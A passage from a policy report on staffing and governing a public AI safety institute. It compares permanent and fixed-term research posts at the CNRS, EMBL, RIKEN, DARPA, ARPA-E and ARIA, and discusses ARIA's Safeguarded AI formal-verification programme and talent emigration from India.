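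A 2007 law allows German employers to keep academics on fixed terms for six years before the doctorate and six years after it. Grants pay for most of these posts, so they end when the grant does (*Science's temporary workforce* describes similar problems across Europe). In *#IchbinHannah and the fight for permanent jobs for postdocs* (2022), the neurologist Ulrich Dirnagl argues that the result is extreme competition, which drives out many able young scientists. He says contracts often last less than a year.

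An AI safety institute that copied only the top of this system would give its best terms to senior staff, although junior staff are the most likely to leave, judging by American universities.

### The CNRS

The CNRS gives researchers security much earlier. It has over 34,000 staff in 1,130 research units, many of which it shares with universities. Its permanent researchers are civil servants who, unlike university lecturers, don't have to teach.

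The CNRS hires its permanent researchers through national competitions. A committee of scientists in the candidate's field first decides who is good enough and ranks them. A second panel, chaired by the head of the CNRS institute that is hiring, makes the final choice and usually follows that ranking. In 2023 about 5,000 people competed for about 250 research posts, according to France's state auditors, the Cour des comptes.

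The competitions reward past work, which has pushed up the age of entry. The average recruit was 30 in 2006 and is now 34, although mathematicians still get in at about 30. The auditors warned that postdoctoral researchers might go abroad or join a company while waiting. However, a high entry age lets the CNRS see more of a candidate's work before making a commitment that may last 30 years.

#### Pay and the value of freedom

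On average, a researcher on the normal junior grade earns €3,825 a month before tax (about €46,000 a year), and a first-class research director earns €5,966 (about €72,000 a year). The director's pay is close to what the AI Security Institute pays at the lowest level of its technical scale.

The CNRS has some freedom to pay its best researchers more but hardly uses it. Its individual merit bonus is a flat €3,500, although the rules allow up to €12,000. The CNRS's own guidelines let managers vary the amount for 5% of recipients, and in 2023 they did so for 0.2%. The head of the CNRS told the auditors that this was partly due to a national pay agreement, which requires at least 45% of researchers to receive the bonus and so spreads the money thinly.

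Inventors are an exception, because they get an uncapped share of the income from their inventions. One employee received more than €2.8 million in 2023. An AI safety institute could not rely on this kind of reward, since a test that finds a dangerous flaw rarely earns royalties.

Researchers do seem to value the freedom they get in place of higher pay. When the auditors asked about sharing out university teaching among all researchers, almost everyone objected, because the freedom to organise their own work was the main reason to accept lower pay. In a 2023 staff survey with 14,324 responses, 68% said they would apply to the CNRS again. Only 28% thought it was well organised, and paperwork took up an estimated 20–30% of researchers' time in the large units that the auditors surveyed. Administrative work can remove much of the benefit of offering researchers freedom in place of higher pay.

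#### Who leaves

In 2022, 322 permanent researchers left the CNRS for good. Retirements averaged 264 a year between 2013 and 2023, so if 2022 was typical, only about 60 left for other reasons. But French civil servants can join a company on leave or secondment without giving up their status, and these moves may not appear in the count.

The auditors did not count the AI researchers who had left. They doubted that recent pay rises would make French public research competitive in AI, and suggested that the research ministry start collecting statistics on the pay gap. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether the CNRS is losing its strongest AI researchers or a typical sample of them.

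The evidence of trouble is clearer in recruitment. Over a decade, the number of candidates for CNRS research posts in computing fell by more than 40% while the number of posts rose, so the success rate went from 3% to 8%. AI companies can't be the whole explanation, because biology and chemistry lost about half their candidates over the same period. An 8% success rate is still very selective. But if the best computing graduates have stopped applying, the CNRS is losing them before they join, and records of departures won't show it.

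#### Slow renewal

Permanent posts also make it hard to change direction. Staff numbers at the CNRS's computing institute rose by only 3% between 2013 and 2023, while AI became one of the most important fields in science. The auditors blamed the lack of a long-term scientific strategy and a budget process that requires every institute's leaders to agree. Permanent posts make both problems worse, because managers can move posts to a new field only when someone retires or the budget grows.

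The average age of the permanent researchers rose from 47.1 to 49.9 over the same decade, partly because the CNRS was hiring fewer people and hiring them at an older age.

A public body that protects permanent staff when money is short tends to fill the gaps with temporary staff. The Cour des comptes' *Rapport public annuel 2015* (2015) found that contract researchers, including PhD students, rose from a fifth of researchers at France's main public science agencies in 2006 to a third in 2013. At the CNRS, permanent staff fell by 5.3% between 2013 and 2023, while total staff rose slightly.

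Despite this, the CNRS still has a good reputation. According to the CNRS (2025), the auditors described its excellence as universally acknowledged, but this is weak evidence of research quality because it comes from a financial audit. In a November 2025 survey by the CNRS's scientific council, the heads of research units were still strongly attached to the organisation's model but worried about falling staff numbers and core funding.

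### The European Molecular Biology Laboratory

Ten countries founded EMBL in 1974, and more than 20 now support it. Its main site is in Heidelberg, Germany. Like the LMB, EMBL gives young scientists small groups, core funding and shared equipment, but it hardly ever offers them a permanent post.

New group leaders at EMBL receive a five-year contract. They can stay for up to nine years if the scientific advisory committee reviews them favourably, according to *Group leader recruitment*. EMBL pays for the leader, a technician, an average of two PhD students and a year of a postdoctoral researcher's time. A group of four or five people therefore needs no outside grants, which matters more than usual when its leader can stay for only nine years at most.

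Ewan Birney, a geneticist at EMBL, explains that the limit brings in fresh ideas and encourages scientists to take their expertise elsewhere. The second reason probably matters to the governments that fund EMBL, since the scientists they help to train often return to their own universities. Iain Mattaj, a former head of the laboratory, gave another reason in an interview published by EMBL (2023). He said that people who have to succeed in a short time have a strong incentive, but the laboratory has to organise itself so that they can. It does this partly by providing free central services.

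EMBL's nine-year limit applies to most staff, but not all. Birney joined around 2000 and still leads a research group there. Yet EMBL recently applied the same limit to a post in its personnel department, where there is less need for fresh scientific ideas.

#### Where leavers go

Most former EMBL scientists stay in public or academic research. In a 2015 survey, 76% of former scientific staff were working at a university or research institute and 16% in industry (Miller and Hadley, 2017, *Alumni Impact Report 2017*). Among former technical staff, 33% were in industry. Only a third of the alumni invited replied, and people whose careers went badly may have been less willing to answer.

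*The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* avoids that problem by searching for public information on all 2,284 people who finished a PhD or postdoctoral post there between 1997 and 2020. By 2021, about 28% led their own academic research group and 15% did research in industry. Of those who received their PhDs between 2000 and 2005, 37% had become group leaders, compared with 34% at Stanford. EMBL therefore seems to train junior scientists about as well as a leading university. The study doesn't show what happens to group leaders when their nine years end.

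Researchers who leave sometimes take whole teams with them. The biologists Kai Simons and Francis Stewart moved their laboratories from EMBL in Heidelberg to Dresden in the early 2000s, and a former EMBL employee credited the newcomers with changing the research direction of Dresden's technical university. EMBL had to rebuild after they left, although their skills stayed in Europe.

Paul Nurse, whose review of British research criticised short fellowships, adopted a longer version of EMBL's model at the Francis Crick Institute in London. Early-career group leaders could stay for up to 12 years but could not expect tenure. Nurse described the aim as training them to the highest standards and then "exporting them elsewhere".

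Training researchers who then leave works well in biology because universities across Europe have permanent posts for them. AI safety researchers are more likely to leave for the companies whose models they have been testing. This could make those companies safer, but the government that trained them would have fewer people to check the companies' claims.

### RIKEN

RIKEN's fixed terms came about mainly for budgetary reasons. Robitzski reports in *Many Japanese Scientists’ Jobs at Risk from Labor Law Loophole* that the Japanese government wanted to expand research but was reluctant to add many permanent employees to the public payroll. Many scientists therefore received temporary contracts with lower pay and fewer benefits. RIKEN's union has claimed that nearly 80% of its researchers and clerical workers were on fixed terms.

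A 2013 change to employment law was supposed to give such workers more security. It let people who had been on fixed-term contracts for more than five years demand an open-ended one. For researchers the threshold was ten years, according to Japan Press Weekly's *4,500 non-regular researchers at national universities and research institutes may face dismissals* (2022). (The outlet is linked to the Japanese Communist Party, which campaigned against the dismissals.)

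The law gave employers a reason to let people go just before they qualified. RIKEN's work rules limited researchers' total employment to ten years, and the first large group was due to reach the limit in March 2023. In 2018 a Communist lawmaker warned that the rule could eventually affect more than 2,100 people, Japan Press Weekly reported.

A year before the 2023 deadline, the union expected about 600 people to lose their jobs and as many as 60 research teams to break up, according to Japan Press Weekly. RIKEN (2022) estimated that 380 were at risk, including 203 working under the special ten-year rule and 177 in 42 laboratories that were about to close. That total was more than twice the 170 researchers who had left each year when their terms ended. RIKEN attributed the departures to projects ending, while the union accused it of evading the law. Across Japan, about 4,500 researchers at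 national universities and institutes faced the same deadline.

Staff went on strike, and the Science Council of Japan called on the government and research institutions to work together on a solution, according to General Union's *2022/7/12 Statement by Science Council of Japan on “Mass Dismissal”* (2022). RIKEN's new leaders, who had taken office that April, then dropped the limit on the total length of employment. Researchers whose projects were ending could apply for new ones, and those who moved without a break in employment would gain the right to ask for a permanent post.

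RIKEN advertised 175 research and technical posts and planned to move up to 50 people into management support. Its president could also extend a contract if a major result seemed likely within a few years. RIKEN announced these measures almost six months before the deadline, when the 380 people were still only at risk of leaving. Some of them may have found another post there.

The wider problem continued after the deadline. In 2023, 19,047 people at Japanese universities and research agencies were working under the ten-year exception, according to a survey reported by JST, Japan's science and technology agency. More than two-thirds of their employers still restricted contract renewals or total years of employment, though half had their own system for making people permanent.

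RIKEN has kept its fixed terms but made some of them more attractive. RIKEN (2023) announced a programme to hire three early-career team leaders a year, one of them through a scheme for women. The programme offers start-up money and research support for seven years.

EMBL and RIKEN had almost the same time limit, so contract length cannot explain why only RIKEN had a crisis. EMBL tells people about the limit when they join and reviews them after five years, and they leave a few at a time. At RIKEN, a change in the law gave people who had started in different years the same deadline, and many of them were doing work that had to continue. An AI safety institute that hires most of its founding team in one year on identical contracts could create a similar deadline for itself.

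### What changes when researchers get tenure

None of these four histories shows how a permanent post changes a person's work. American universities provide better evidence because tenure, their version of a permanent post, comes at a known date. New professors usually have several years to prove themselves, and then they either get tenure or have to leave.

In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues followed 12,611 professors in 15 fields who received tenure between 2012 and 2015. They compared each person's publications in the five years before tenure with those in the five years after.

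Output rose steeply before tenure and usually peaked the year before the decision. In laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, output then stayed high, and most researchers published more per year after tenure than before. In mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, output fell after tenure. Hardly any researchers stopped publishing altogether.

Tripodi and colleagues suggest that teamwork may explain the difference. A laboratory head has grants to renew, and students and postdoctoral researchers who need publications for their own careers, so tenure removes only part of the pressure. An AI safety institute that does research in teams would probably resemble a laboratory more than a mathematics department, although secure core funding would remove the pressure to win grants.

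Papers became more novel after tenure, in that they combined earlier research in more unusual ways. About two-thirds of professors started at least one new topic, and about a third dropped an old one. However, a smaller share of their papers reached the top 5% by citations, and the number of such papers generally fell too. Post-tenure papers on new topics did better than those that continued old ones.

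This fits the idea that security encourages people to take risks, but Tripodi and colleagues do not claim that tenure caused the changes. The number of highly cited papers could have fallen partly because universities give tenure to people who have just had a successful few years, and some of that success is luck that may not continue. Researchers who were denied tenure are missing from the main comparison, so the study can't show how much good work universities lost by making them leave.

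Tripodi and colleagues also looked at people with similar PhDs who had moved to Europe or joined American government organisations such as national laboratories. These researchers' output changed smoothly, without the sharp turn around the tenure date, so ageing is unlikely to explain that turn. This also suggests that a government institute shouldn't expect a burst of effort unless its researchers face a decision as important as tenure.

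Professors' output varied least just before tenure, and the differences grew afterwards. People behave more alike when they face the same test, so an institute learns more about who will keep working hard by watching them after it, but that information is harder to act on if they already hold permanent posts.

### Weighing permanence against renewal

A hiring mistake is much more expensive in a permanent post. If an institute mistakenly made a researcher on £145,000 permanent after six years, and that person stayed for another 24, the salary alone would come to about £3.5 million. Under a nine-year limit, the same mistake would cost three more years' salary, or £435,000.

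But a time limit also removes people the institute would like to keep. The formula for selective exit can show which effect is larger if it uses the length of time people stay instead of yearly exit rates. Suppose again that one recruit in five is outstanding. If outstanding recruits stay for *A* years on average and the others for *B* years, the outstanding share of staff settles at

0.2*A* / (0.2*A* + 0.8*B*)

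The table assumes that a full career lasts 30 years and that researchers who are not outstanding leave only when the institute makes them. The last column also assumes that companies hire away about 9% of the outstanding researchers each year. At that rate, outstanding researchers stay for an average of ten years in a permanent post and six years under a nine-year limit.

| Type of post | Outstanding share if companies hire nobody | Outstanding share if companies hire 9% of the outstanding a year |
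|---|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 20% | 8% |
| Permanent after six years, with half of the others passing the review | 29% | 12% |
| Permanent after six years, with none of the others passing | 56% | 29% |
| Nine years for everyone | 20% | 14% |
| Nine years, but the others leave after five | 31% | 23% |

When companies compete for staff, permanent posts produce both the best and the worst results in the last column, depending on how strict the reviewers are. If reviewers let half of the ordinary researchers through, the institute would do slightly better to make everyone leave after nine years. The time limit therefore protects an institute that doubts its own willingness to turn people down.

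These percentages depend on simple assumptions. Real reviewers sometimes pass weak researchers and reject strong ones, and some of the people they reject would have improved. The CNRS resembles the first row because it offers permanent posts from the start, but it rejects about 95% of candidates, so the outstanding share of its recruits may be far higher than a fifth. A permanent post may also attract better applicants than a temporary one, which would raise the figures in the first three rows.

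Fixed terms also affect what people choose to work on. A scientist who will need a new job in two years has good reason to finish papers that future employers will notice and to avoid projects that might fail or take too long. At an AI safety institute, the next employer may also be a company whose model the scientist is testing now. Someone whose contract is about to end therefore has more to lose from a harsh report than a colleague with a permanent post, though most people would still report what they found.

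Fixed-term contracts don't guarantee turnover either. About a third of university researchers in Britain have been on temporary contracts for more than ten years, according to *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts* (Menard and Shinton, 2022). Their universities have the disadvantages of an insecure workforce without the turnover meant to justify it.

### Which posts suit which role

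*Research leaders* have the strongest case for permanent posts, provided they have to earn them. They choose the long projects on which risk-taking matters most, and in the survey by Myers and Tham, longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks than untenured ones. An institute could appoint leaders for six years, as the LMB does, and then let outside experts decide who should stay. Comparing institutes in the same field, as Max Planck does, would help those experts avoid lowering their standards for people they know.

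If a government doubts that its institute will ever turn a leader down, EMBL's nine-year limit is safer. It would suit an institute in a country with strong universities, where researchers who leave could continue safety research in public. In a country where almost all the good jobs are at AI companies, the limit would mostly supply those companies with experienced staff.

The Harnack principle gives a director complete freedom to choose the subject, but a ministry that needs models tested can't easily grant that freedom. A government could still let a chosen scientist design and staff the institute's research division, while an official or a second director runs the testing. The institute should also not depend so heavily on one person that it would lose its purpose if that person left.

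*Engineers who maintain testing systems* should usually have permanent posts, and should get them sooner than research leaders. Managers can tell within a year or two whether an engineer's software works, and other teams depend on the engineer's knowledge, which is hard to write down. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives similar reasons in its staff rules for having both kinds of contract. Fixed-term contracts let it adjust staff numbers as projects change and give young people experience, while its long and complex projects require a stable group of specialists.

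One of the CNRS's regional offices in southern France reported annual turnover of 24% in its services overall and 73% among contract staff. The auditors found that turnover led to vacancies, repeated training and loss of knowledge about ongoing work. These support staff were mostly administrators, but an institute has the same problem when its testing software breaks after the person who wrote it leaves.

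Permanent posts alone won't attract engineers. The number of candidates in the CNRS's competitions for engineers and technicians fell by 61% over about a decade, while the number of posts rose by 59%. Former technical staff from EMBL were also more likely than scientists to be in industry. An institute would therefore have to offer higher pay as well as permanent posts, and give engineers time to learn new methods so that their skills don't become outdated along with the systems they maintain.

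Early-career researchers are the best candidates for fixed terms, because an institute knows the least about them and they gain the most from moving around. The terms need to be long enough for real research, such as five to seven years, with money for equipment and an assistant. That would be close to what EMBL and RIKEN now offer their young leaders, whereas the AI Security Institute has advertised six-month contracts for some junior posts.

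Some researchers should be able to lead a group straight after graduate training. A fifth of group leaders at Janelia, HHMI's research campus in Virginia, started this way, according to *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*. This would help an AI safety institute hire people before companies make them large offers. It would also lead to more hiring mistakes, which is another reason to start with a fixed term.

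The best fixed-term researchers need a route to a permanent post. France has created one with its junior professorships, which give a young researcher €200,000 over three years and can lead directly to a senior permanent post. The CNRS opened 25 in 2022 and planned 53 for 2024. Trade unions complain that this creates "two-speed" public research, and it does give a few people much better terms than their colleagues. But a national competition that treats everyone equally has not stopped the number of computing candidates from dwindling.

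The timing of the decision matters almost as much as the outcome. If the institute decides two years before a contract ends, people it wants to keep don't have to start looking for other jobs, and those it turns down have time to find one. The institute could also stop anyone who is applying to an AI company from working on tests of that company's models. French rules let the CNRS attach conditions when an employee leaves for a company, such as a temporary ban on contacting their old laboratory. An AI safety institute could use similar conditions to protect confidential test methods, but a long ban on working for AI companies would discourage many good researchers from joining.

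## DARPA and ARIA

Some public research bodies don't try to keep their scientific leaders. The best known is DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which hires programme managers for a few years to direct risky projects at outside laboratories. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows the same model, and one of its programmes pays for AI safety research. Unlike the AI institutes in London and Washington, ARIA has a founding law that limits ministers' control over it.

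### How DARPA works

The US government created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. By 2021 it had about 100 programme managers and an annual budget of roughly $3 billion, or $30 million per manager, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). It has no laboratories of its own, so companies, universities, non-profits and federal laboratories do the research under contract.

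A DARPA programme manager designs a programme, chooses teams to fund and sets milestones before work begins. Managers can ask other scientists to review proposals but don't have to, whereas managers at the National Science Foundation have to use review panels and mostly follow their rankings. If a project misses its milestones, the DARPA manager can end it quickly and move the money elsewhere. Senior officials have to agree to start or stop a project, but the manager has far more say than managers at other federal agencies.

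Some DARPA projects have failed badly. The agency once studied telepathy for spying, and it paid for a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the Vietnamese jungle until its director cancelled what he called a "damn fool" project. But DARPA also helped develop the internet, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation. Those successes are impressive, but they are weak evidence for its management methods, because an agency that has spent billions of dollars a year for decades should have some.

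DARPA can pay more than most government agencies. The US Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering* lets DARPA's director fill up to 140 posts without following civil service hiring rules, at up to 150% of the vice president's pay. That is a little under $450,000, which is more than the Federation of American Scientists' estimate for new PhDs at AI companies but less than half its estimate for senior researchers. The appointments last up to four years and can be extended by two. This time limit probably makes the salaries easier to defend, because the government is not committing to pay them for a whole career.

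### What the time limit does to quality

About a quarter of DARPA's programme managers leave each year, but a time limit for everyone keeps the strongest from leaving much faster than the rest. The share of outstanding managers should therefore stay close to their share among recruits, as long as companies don't hire the best ones early.

The difficulty then shifts to recruitment, because DARPA has to find about 25 good managers every year. Current and former managers help find candidates, and the Congressional Research Service reports concern that this draws people, mostly men, from the same networks. If new managers are always about as good as the current ones, quality stays the same, but an agency that has had a few bad years can't recover without recruiting outside those networks.

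Supporters think the time limit also changes how people behave. DARPA's *Program Managers* credits it with creating urgency. In *Building a Culture of Risk Taking*, Gerbi (2023) argues that managers who can't build a career at the agency have no reason to compete for promotion, so they can criticise one another's ideas frankly. Both accounts come from inside such agencies. But managers who will soon need another job may hesitate to cancel a project at a company or university that could hire them.

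### Evidence from the energy agency

Better evidence comes from ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, describe its staff as holding "real options", a finance term for the right to change an investment after seeing how it develops. Staff can abandon a project, or cut or expand its budget or timetable, whereas most public funders intervene very little after awarding a grant.

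A hypothetical example shows why the right to stop projects early is valuable. An agency has £40 million, and each project costs £1 million a year for four years. Four projects in ten would succeed if they ran to the end. If the agency never stops a project, it can fund ten, and four succeed. If its managers can recognise the six failures after one year, ten projects cost £22 million, because six end after the first £1 million. The full £40 million then pays for about 18 projects, of which about seven succeed.

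The managers don't need very good judgement. Suppose they stop all the failures but also half of the projects that would have succeeded. Ten projects now cost £16 million and produce two successes, so £40 million buys 25 projects and five successes, still one more than an agency that never stops anything. This depends on a good supply of new ideas and on failures becoming clear early. It also assumes that managers stop the failures, which is harder when the people who would lose their project are colleagues in the same institute.

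In a separate paper, Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's programme directors tended to fund proposals that expert reviewers disagreed about, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called creative. The NIH, by comparison, was less likely to renew grants for work that departed from the mainstream. ARPA-E's choices did not significantly reduce short-term performance, but that is a poor test of an agency meant to produce breakthroughs, which may take decades to appear.

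Nobody has shown that the model as a whole causes those breakthroughs. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) judged that empowered directors and active management help create the conditions for success, but that an agency could succeed without them or fail with them. Adam Russell, who had worked at such agencies for 11 years when he helped start one for health, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* his surprise at how little anyone knew about what makes them work. The results are also disputed. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* quotes ARPA-E's complaint that a study of its start-ups had left out those that came from university research.

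Pierre Azoulay, who led the HHMI study, and his co-authors Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that the model suits research with a definite mission, on early-stage technologies, in fields where the existing system of innovation works badly. Research on new ways to prove that an AI system is safe could meet all three conditions. Testing each new AI model before release has a mission, but it is a recurring service with no end point at which a manager could declare success and leave.

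### What the ARIA Act protects

In 2020 the British government announced plans to invest £800 million in an independent funder of high-risk research, according to the explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022). The table lists the main protections in the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) and the powers ministers kept.

| Matter | Protection | What ministers can still do |
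|---|---|---|
| Research | Ministers can give directions only on national security grounds | Attach conditions to ARIA's grant |
| Executives | The chair appoints them; ministers can block or remove them only on national security grounds | Appoint the chair, and remove the chair on any grounds they consider appropriate |
| Staff | ARIA hires its own staff, who are not civil servants | Refuse consent to their pay |
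| Failure | ARIA can favour research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure | Ask ARIA for information about its work |
| Survival | Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until 2032, and then need the approval of both Houses of Parliament | Cut or withhold the grant |

ARIA keeps these powers when governments reorganise because its right to appoint staff is written into law. The AI Security Institute's hiring exceptions belonged to a ministry that the government has since broken up.

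ARIA's protection is weakest on funding. Ministers "may" make grants to it but don't have to, and Parliament approves its spending limit each year. Without a grant, ARIA would still legally exist until 2032 but couldn't function. The White House budget office once proposed eliminating ARPA-E's funding (Goldstein et al., 2020). ARIA does have some practical protection, because it had £514 million of active research agreements in March 2026 and a sudden cut would leave many of the teams it funds unpaid.

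The national security exception would be a more serious weakness for an AI safety institute than for ARIA. Ministers can use it whenever they consider a direction "necessary or expedient", which is an easy test to meet. They would struggle to invoke national security over most of what ARIA funds, such as work on new materials and brain implants, but an institute that tests whether models can help people build weapons works on national security almost every day. A minister could probably use the same wording to lawfully suppress an embarrassing finding. A law for such an institute would need a narrower exception, such as one requiring ministers to put each direction in writing, give it an end date and report it to a committee of MPs with security clearance.

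### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two. One of the first was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, who designed the Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. That is about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of the AI Security Institute's budget.

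The programme tries to replace testing with proof, because a proof can, within limits, rule out dangerous behaviour that tests might miss. Researchers first write a mathematical model of a system, such as a power grid and the AI that controls it. They then write a specification, for instance that the AI must not raise the probability of a blackout above a set limit, and look for a certificate, which is evidence that the modelled system meets the specification.

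One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, *V*, which gives every state of the grid a number. The number is zero when the grid is stable and positive otherwise. If *x* is the current state and *x*′ is the next one, the researchers need to show that

*V*(*x*′) < *V*(*x*)

for every unstable state *x*. The grid then always moves towards stability. Finding a suitable *V* can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier. An AI can therefore do the search while a small, trusted program checks the answer, and nobody has to trust the AI. The proof is only as good as the model and the specification, so people still have to check that these describe the real grid and the right goal.

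Dalrymple originally planned to demonstrate such guarantees in industry and so build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that enforced the guarantees. ARIA has since changed the plan twice.

The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI to use the programme's tools. It moved the £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to the tools themselves. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple had told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. The chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed on a call, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded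 AI pivot* (2025).

ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for uses in industry and turned to cybersecurity. It explained that AI progress had disproved one of the programme's assumptions, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, adds in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by letting large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct.

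The new aim has a precedent in a DARPA programme that used formally verified software to protect military systems, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, created that programme. The software held up against sustained attacks, but formal verification used to take a great deal of human work, which grew quickly with the size of the system. Safeguarded AI is a bet that AI can do most of that work.

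The results are still early. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and is working with industrial partners to build and test its tools. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. It later invited proposals in quarterly rounds, and its *Safeguarded AI* funding page said that some rounds might produce no awards. With a year left, the programme has shown that ARIA can change direction quickly, but not yet that the programme's proofs make an important system safer.

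The changes look sensible. A committee might have spent the £18 million just because the call was already open. But the applicants had probably put weeks of work into proposals that nobody would fund. If ARIA cancels calls often, good teams may stop applying.

### Secrecy, memory and outside laboratories

Unlike most public bodies, ARIA does not have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Like the intelligence services, it is also exempt from British procurement law. Critics see these exemptions as weak accountability for an agency that spent £152 million in 2025–26. Defenders reply that a small staff (ARIA had 86 people in March 2026) should not spend its time on paperwork, and that others already check its work. The state's auditor examines its accounts, ministers can demand information, and its annual report goes to Parliament. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26*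 (2026) admits some failures; for example, only three of eight new programmes met a target for geographical diversity.

Auditors can tell whether ARIA spent its money properly, but they are less able to judge whether a director chose a friend's weak project over a stranger's good one. An AI safety institute has less need for an exemption from freedom of information law, which already lets public bodies withhold material that would harm national security or commercial interests. That covers most of what an institute has good reason to keep secret. If the institute also asks the public to trust its judgement of powerful companies, the harm from secrecy would outweigh the savings in paperwork.

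Short terms also cause an agency to lose knowledge of its past work. Critics of DARPA say new managers repeat work because nobody remembers the earlier attempt. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents turnover as a strength and uses the Safeguarded AI handover as its example. Dalrymple left the director's post after almost three years, and ARIA replaced him with Ammann. But Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began, and Dalrymple stayed as an adviser. The handover went smoothly because ARIA kept the people who knew the work, so it provides little evidence about what happens when they leave.

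Work on ARIA's first programme on collective decision-making stopped when its director went on extended leave. ARIA now lists changes of key personnel among its three main operational risks, and has written standard guides to important jobs so that knowledge isn't lost when someone leaves. It also keeps most of its executives on open-ended contracts. Hiring directors in cohorts creates another risk, because several directors' terms end together, as RIKEN's researchers' terms did on a larger scale.

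The model also depends on having good laboratories to fund. In 2025–26 universities won 38% of ARIA's research money, non-profits 29%, companies 21% and other public bodies 12%. Britain has strong university groups in mathematics and biology, so the model works well for much of ARIA's portfolio. In AI, many of the best-equipped laboratories belong to the companies whose models a safety institute has to test, and paying them to study their own products would compromise its independence. The cancelled £18 million also suggests that a public funder has little reason to pay for abilities that companies are about to develop with far larger budgets. It can do more good by funding work that companies neglect, such as free tools that let outsiders check a proof.

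ARIA's closeness to industry would also cause problems for a testing institute. Its advisers include Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and DeepMind gives ARIA's researchers free AI tools. These ties are useful to a funder of science, but a testing institute with the same adviser would have to show why its reports on Google's models should be trusted.

### Testing cannot end with a programme

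A safety institute has to test new models for as long as companies release them. Its staff need to keep the testing software running and remember how earlier models behaved and which attacks worked. If a quarter of the staff left every year, the institute would always be training replacements, some of whom would have to wait years for the highest security clearance. DARPA avoids this problem because the research teams stay at their own laboratories when a programme manager leaves.

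Supporters of the model could reply that it was never meant for testing, and that a government can have both kinds of body, as Britain does. ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with the AI Security Institute in July 2025. ARIA could sensibly pay for new methods, while the institute's permanent staff use the good ones. A smaller country could run both inside one institute, with a permanent testing division and a few fixed-term programme directors who fund outside research. The AI Security Institute's grants for 60 outside projects suggest that one organisation can do both jobs.

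### What an institute could adopt separately

An institute can stop projects early without using fixed terms or outside teams. Doing so would have helped the Alan Turing Institute, which took on hundreds of projects before its managers began closing them in large numbers. An institute that employs its own researchers would have to keep their jobs secure when it stops their projects, or managers would be reluctant to stop anything and researchers would hide bad news. ARIA can stop projects more quickly because it doesn't employ the people working on them.

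An institute could just as easily copy the freedom to fund proposals that divide reviewers. A director could set aside perhaps a tenth of the research budget for projects that at least one expert thought excellent and another thought hopeless. Publishing the reasons for each choice afterwards would discourage favouritism without giving a committee a veto.

Special pay would need legislation in the United States. Congress has already accepted much more generous limits for defence research at DARPA than H.R. 9363 would set for the American centre. An institute that copied DARPA's limits should drop the time limit for engineers and testers, since it would otherwise lose its most expensive experts just as they became most useful.

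Legal protection is the part of ARIA's design most valuable to an AI safety institute, which could have it without funding research the way ARIA does. Parliament could protect a testing body from dissolution and have its executives appointed independently, as it did for ARIA, while letting staff stay for whole careers. It would also have to close gaps that matter little to ARIA, by narrowing the national security exception, limiting the grounds for removing the chair and promising funding for several years. Ministers may be less willing to give up control over a body whose findings could embarrass them, or offend a company they want to attract, than over one that funds research into new materials.

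## Researchers who go abroad from India, Canada and China

Pay, secure posts and a founding law can help an institute keep researchers, but another country may still offer them more. Most of the leading AI companies outside China are American, so a company that hires a researcher away from a public institute is often foreign. India, Canada and China have all spent public money on elite research or training, and their records show that excellence in either can increase emigration as well as reduce it.

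### India's institutes of technology

The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) are public engineering universities that admit undergraduates only by their score in a national exam. In 2010, about 450,000 people competed for fewer than 10,000 places. A programmer found a way to download that year's results and published them with the candidates' names, so economists could follow both candidates who stayed in India and those who left.

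In *Top Talent, Elite Colleges, and Migration*, Choudhury, Ganguli and Gaulé (2023) looked for the career histories of 2,470 top scorers. They found almost 90% of them and assumed that the rest had stayed in India. By 2018, nine of the top ten, 62% of the top 100 and 36% of the top 1,000 had emigrated. About two-thirds of the emigrants went to the United States, and most left for a master's degree or a PhD.

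Across the whole sample, 34% emigrated, so only the very top scorers left at unusually high rates. This is selective exit on a national scale, although an exam taken at about 18 is an imperfect measure of research ability.

Students at the five oldest IITs, which have the strongest reputations, were about 5 percentage points more likely to go abroad for graduate school than students elsewhere with the same exam score. Nearly all of the difference came from PhDs, which only 4% of students at less prestigious institutions went abroad to pursue. Comparing students with equal scores accounts for ability and the choice of colleges open to them, but not for ambition. Some students may have chosen a famous institute because they already hoped to emigrate.

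A natural experiment, in which an outside event changes only one thing, largely avoids this problem. In June 2012 the engineering college of Banaras Hindu University became an IIT. Officials had been discussing the change since the 1970s, so students who enrolled between 2009 and 2011 could not have known it would happen before they graduated. The staff and curriculum stayed the same, but these students graduated with IIT degrees.

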